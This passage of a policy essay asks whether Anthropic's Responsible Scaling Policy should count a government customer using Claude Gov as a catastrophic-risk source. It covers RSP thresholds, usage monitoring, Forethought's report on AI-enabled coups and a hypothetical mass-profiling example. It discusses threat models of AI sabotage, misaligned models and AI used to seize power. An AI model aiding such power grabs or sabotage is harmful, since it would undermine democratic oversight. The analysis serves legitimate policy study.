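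An exception could require someone with access to the classified network to check how the agency uses the model. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, so a contract could have an inspector general review the scores and report the number of serious cases to Anthropic without revealing prompts. Anthropic could also grant exceptions for a fixed period and supply a new model only after a satisfactory review.

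Either arrangement would need the agency's agreement, and a customer with other suppliers can refuse. Anthropic's stand limited what the Department could do with Claude, but the Department moved the work to competitors' models. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, the competitors' contracts are supposed to allow any lawful use.

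## Should a government customer count as a source of catastrophic risk?

The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms and did not come from the RSP. The policy covers a short list of catastrophes and guards mostly against amateurs, thieves and hostile states. Since version 2.0, it has had no threshold for a lawful government that uses Claude to escape the checks on its own power. Version 3.0 touches on the subject only in recommendations to the whole industry. There is a good case for filling this gap, but a threshold modeled on the one for biological weapons would be a poor way to do it.

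### Whom does the policy guard against?

Each threat in the RSP comes with an assumption about who would do the harm:

| Threat | RSP versions | Assumed wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2.0 to 2.2 | People with basic technical training |
| The same weapons, at a more expert level | 2.1 and 2.2 | A moderately resourced state program |
| Automated AI research | 2.0 to 2.2 | A model with the wrong goals, or a state that steals the weights |
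| Cyber operations (under watch, with no threshold) | 2.0 to 2.2 | Not specified |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | 3.0 to 3.4 | Individuals and small teams |
| New types of chemical or biological weapons | 3.0 to 3.4 | Well-funded teams with expert help |
| Sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings | 3.0 to 3.4 | The AI system itself |
| Automated research in key fields | 3.0 to 3.4 | Users backed by powerful states, company insiders, or the AI system |

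The threshold for state weapons programs is the closest the older versions come to treating a government as a wrongdoer. Anthropic added it in March 2025, the same month the Department of War began using Claude Gov. A model reaches the threshold if, for example, it could bring a team of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A country that already has first-rate experts would gain less from such a model, so the threshold is a poor fit for the United States. It also covers only weapons. Its replacement in version 3.0 mentions expert-backed teams but not states.

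The entry on cyber operations is closer to what an American agency might do with Claude. It describes "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", which are ordinary work for an offensive cyber unit. But Anthropic promised only to study this ability and consider tiered access to it.

Elsewhere, version 2.2 treats the US government as a partner. Anthropic promises to notify it about ASL-3 models and mentions going to law enforcement as one possible response to a jailbreak. If a competitor built a dangerous model without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then press the government to regulate. These plans make sense when the wrongdoer is a private person or a rival company. If a government agency were misusing the model, Anthropic would have to report the problem to another part of the same government.

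One sentence in version 2.2 requires Anthropic, in a comprehensive assessment, to make a compelling case that it isn't overlooking any threat that carries a substantial amount of risk. The instruction begins with "For each capability threshold", so it more likely concerns overlooked routes to the listed harms, such as an unusual way to make a nerve agent. On a broader reading, Anthropic would also have had to consider abuse by a government customer or explain why the risk was small.

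### Does any version cover the concentration of power?

Version 3.0 has an entry on AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". No earlier version comes as close to naming concentrated power as a danger. The phrase refers to the balance between countries, though, and a government could take control of its own courts and press without changing that balance.

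For AI at that level, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Taken literally, that covers American agencies. But the surrounding text is mostly about jailbreaks and stolen weights, and the US government can buy access, which suggests that Anthropic had foreign states in mind.

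Anthropic is more explicit about the developer's own people. It recommends an internal usage policy with controls strict enough to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic therefore accepts that its own chief executive might misuse Claude, but its recommendations don't mention a head of state.

None of this affected Claude Gov in practice. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. In version 3.4, the entry on automated research applies only once AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own plan for that point includes full logs of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports, but nothing about government customers.

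The recommendations could become somewhat binding later. In an appendix, Anthropic promises that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety along the lines of its recommendations. It would be sensible to worry about concentrated power at that point, because one company would have far better AI than anyone else. But the promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

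A footnote in version 2.2 mentions highly persuasive AI, which a government could use for propaganda. Anthropic thought this ability was too poorly understood to make commitments about. Both the old and new versions leave harms outside the listed catastrophes to the Usage Policy and to research on AI's effects on society.

### The case for including it

Part of the case comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he takes up a question from the film *Contact* about how a civilization survives its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to January 26, 2026, and recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings.

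According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of Amodei's essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He supports using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but is more hesitant about autonomous weapons, mainly because they could leave too few "fingers on the button". That worry applies inside a democracy too, because using a weapon that needs no soldiers requires fewer people to agree.

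Anthropic's rewritten RSP, the framework for its most serious risks, took effect four weeks after the essay and included no threshold for this danger. Two days later, Amodei publicly refused the Department's terms, partly because of this danger. Anthropic evidently considered it serious enough to lose a major customer over, despite leaving it out of the RSP.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to try. The report doesn't discuss Claude Gov, but three of its concerns apply to a model like it.

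A government could replace people who might refuse improper orders with a model that refuses less often. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power. An official who receives an improper order can ask a lawyer, stall or tell a reporter. Claude Gov can decline, but Anthropic trained it to do so less often. Amodei made a similar point in February about fully autonomous weapons, which he said can't be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops.

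This concern is more about future AI than about the known Claude Gov models. As far as is publicly known, those models help analysts rather than replace them, and a model that readily summarizes secret documents is very different from one that is loyal to a particular leader. Forethought's scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, far beyond what existed in April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos for offensive operations, but nothing public suggests that the government has replaced a large part of its workforce with AI.

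Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. Some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so Forethought recommends that developers log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns, taking each user's role into account. Anthropic can't do this with Claude Gov. Secrecy also keeps the press and the public from acting as checks, which leaves oversight to people inside the government, such as inspectors and congressional committees.

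Finally, a usage-policy exception depends on one company's judgment. Anthropic's criteria for choosing agencies are reasonable, but no outsider has to approve the choice, and Anthropic can't recall a delivered model if it chooses badly.

Forethought recommends writing limits into government contracts, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms unilaterally. The weakness of this idea, as the events of 2026 show, is that the Department could replace Anthropic even though it couldn't rewrite Anthropic's contract. Forethought also recommends that militaries use several AI suppliers, so that no single developer can build hidden loyalties into all their systems. That is good protection, but it also makes it easier to drop a supplier that insists on limits.

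### The case against

An elected government has lawful authority, unlike a terrorist who wants a pathogen. Most intelligence work is legitimate, and agencies answer to courts, legislatures and inspectors. Forethought accepts that institutional leaders have legitimate authority and says this makes it hard to specify when an AI system should disobey them.

But those institutions developed when a government needed many people to act on a large scale. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, they could enforce laws selectively against political opponents or greatly expand surveillance without new legislation. A government's lawful authority is therefore a good reason to trust it more than an anonymous user, but a weaker reason to assume existing oversight will keep up.

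A second objection is that nobody elected Amodei to judge the government, and voters can't remove him. Since Forethought also counts the heads of AI companies among the most likely coup leaders, giving them more control over governments could increase the danger of a coup. Anthropic also has money at stake. The Decoder reports that critics of Amodei's essay pointed to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps immigration authorities track migrants.

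This argument is strong against letting Anthropic approve individual operations but much weaker against including the risk in the RSP, which binds only Anthropic. The company would have to assess what a customer could do with a model, decide whether to supply the customer, and explain its reasoning. Anthropic already judges agencies privately when it grants exceptions. An assessment under the RSP could make that judgment easier for others to criticize.

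Democracies also need these tools. If Anthropic treated American agencies as threats, it might slow them down while authoritarian states pressed ahead. Amodei writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He favors excluding a few uses and allowing the rest. In February he said that, to his knowledge, the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

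His answer doesn't address competition. When Anthropic kept its limits, the Department moved the work to other companies, so a stricter RSP might have changed who supplied the AI without making anyone safer. Anthropic gives a similar reason for turning its most ambitious safeguards into recommendations in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer holds back alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument favors a recommendation to the whole industry over a rule for Anthropic alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject out of the RSP.

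The most persuasive objection is that a usage policy suits this problem better. Testers can measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they have no comparable test for whether an agency will abuse its power. Summarizing phone records takes the same skill whether the target is a foreign spy or a local journalist. The harm depends on the customer, the purpose and the law, all of which a usage policy addresses.

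That is right about capability thresholds, but the RSP is no longer limited to them. The relevant column in version 3.0 is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on sabotage depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. Anthropic could describe a risky kind of government use in the same way. The Usage Policy also has a weakness here, because Anthropic can waive a rule in a contract without publishing an assessment or giving a reason.

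### A test case: lawfully bought data about citizens

Anthropic's concern about lawfully bought data is a test of both arguments. Amodei wrote in February that the government can buy records of Americans' locations, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The intelligence agencies have acknowledged that these purchases raise privacy concerns, and members of both parties in Congress have opposed them.

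Suppose an agency buys such records on ten million people and has Claude Gov write a profile of each, listing where they sleep and worship, whom they meet, and which protests they have attended. If an analyst needed two hours per profile, the work would take 20 million hours, or about 10,000 people working full time for a year, whereas 20 people might be enough with Claude.

The smaller staff also makes the program easier to hide. Suppose each person involved independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. With 10,000 analysts, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. With 20, it is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. The figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows how a large staff can make a report likely even when almost everyone stays silent.

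The table shows which rules would forbid the profiles.

| Rule | Forbids the profiles? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2 | No | It has no threshold for surveillance |
| RSP 3.0 to 3.4 | No | The work involves no weapons, sabotage or automated research |
| Anthropic's general Usage Policy, 2026 | Yes | It bars tracking people without consent, including through data already collected |
| Anthropic's help page on exceptions | Yes | It bars domestic surveillance |
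| The Department's terms in January 2026 | Almost certainly | They barred mass surveillance of Americans |
| A contract for "all lawful uses" | No | The agency bought the data legally |
| Forethought's proposed rule that AI follow the law | No | Same reason |
| Forethought's proposed rule against partisan use | Sometimes | It would apply if officials used the profiles for political advantage |

The closest provision in RSP 2.2 requires Anthropic, as a baseline, to enforce a Usage Policy against content that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals". A profile might lead to such harm if officials used it to find and arrest a critic, but writing the profile would be at most an indirect cause.

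The example supports most of the case for counting a government customer as a source of catastrophic risk. A few people could do work that once needed thousands, and citizens who don't know that an agency has profiled them can't challenge it in court. A model trained to refuse less on intelligence work would also be less likely to refuse this kind of task.

It also supports some of the case against coverage, because Anthropic would be forbidding something that Congress has so far allowed. The national defense argument is weaker, because counterintelligence officers may need to investigate some Americans but would hardly need profiles of ten million.

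A database of profiles is a serious invasion of privacy, but not in itself a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. It could contribute to one if a leader used it to find and suppress opponents until elections could no longer remove him. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP defines catastrophic risk to include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the end of democracy in the United States would arguably qualify. Many things would have to go wrong first, but that is also true of other unlikely disasters the RSP covers.

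A usage threshold would fit this risk better than a test of the model. It could apply whenever Anthropic gives a government agency a model that refuses fewer requests and whose use the company can't monitor. Anthropic would then have to explain in its Risk Report what the agency could do to people in its own country, who outside the agency's leadership would notice if it did, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic could adopt this threshold without amending the policy, which already requires each Risk Report to state how the company chooses the catastrophic risks it assesses.

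Such an assessment wouldn't itself forbid the ten million profiles. But if an agency asked Anthropic to replace its ban on mass surveillance with "all lawful uses", the company would have to acknowledge in its report that none of its other rules would prevent those profiles.
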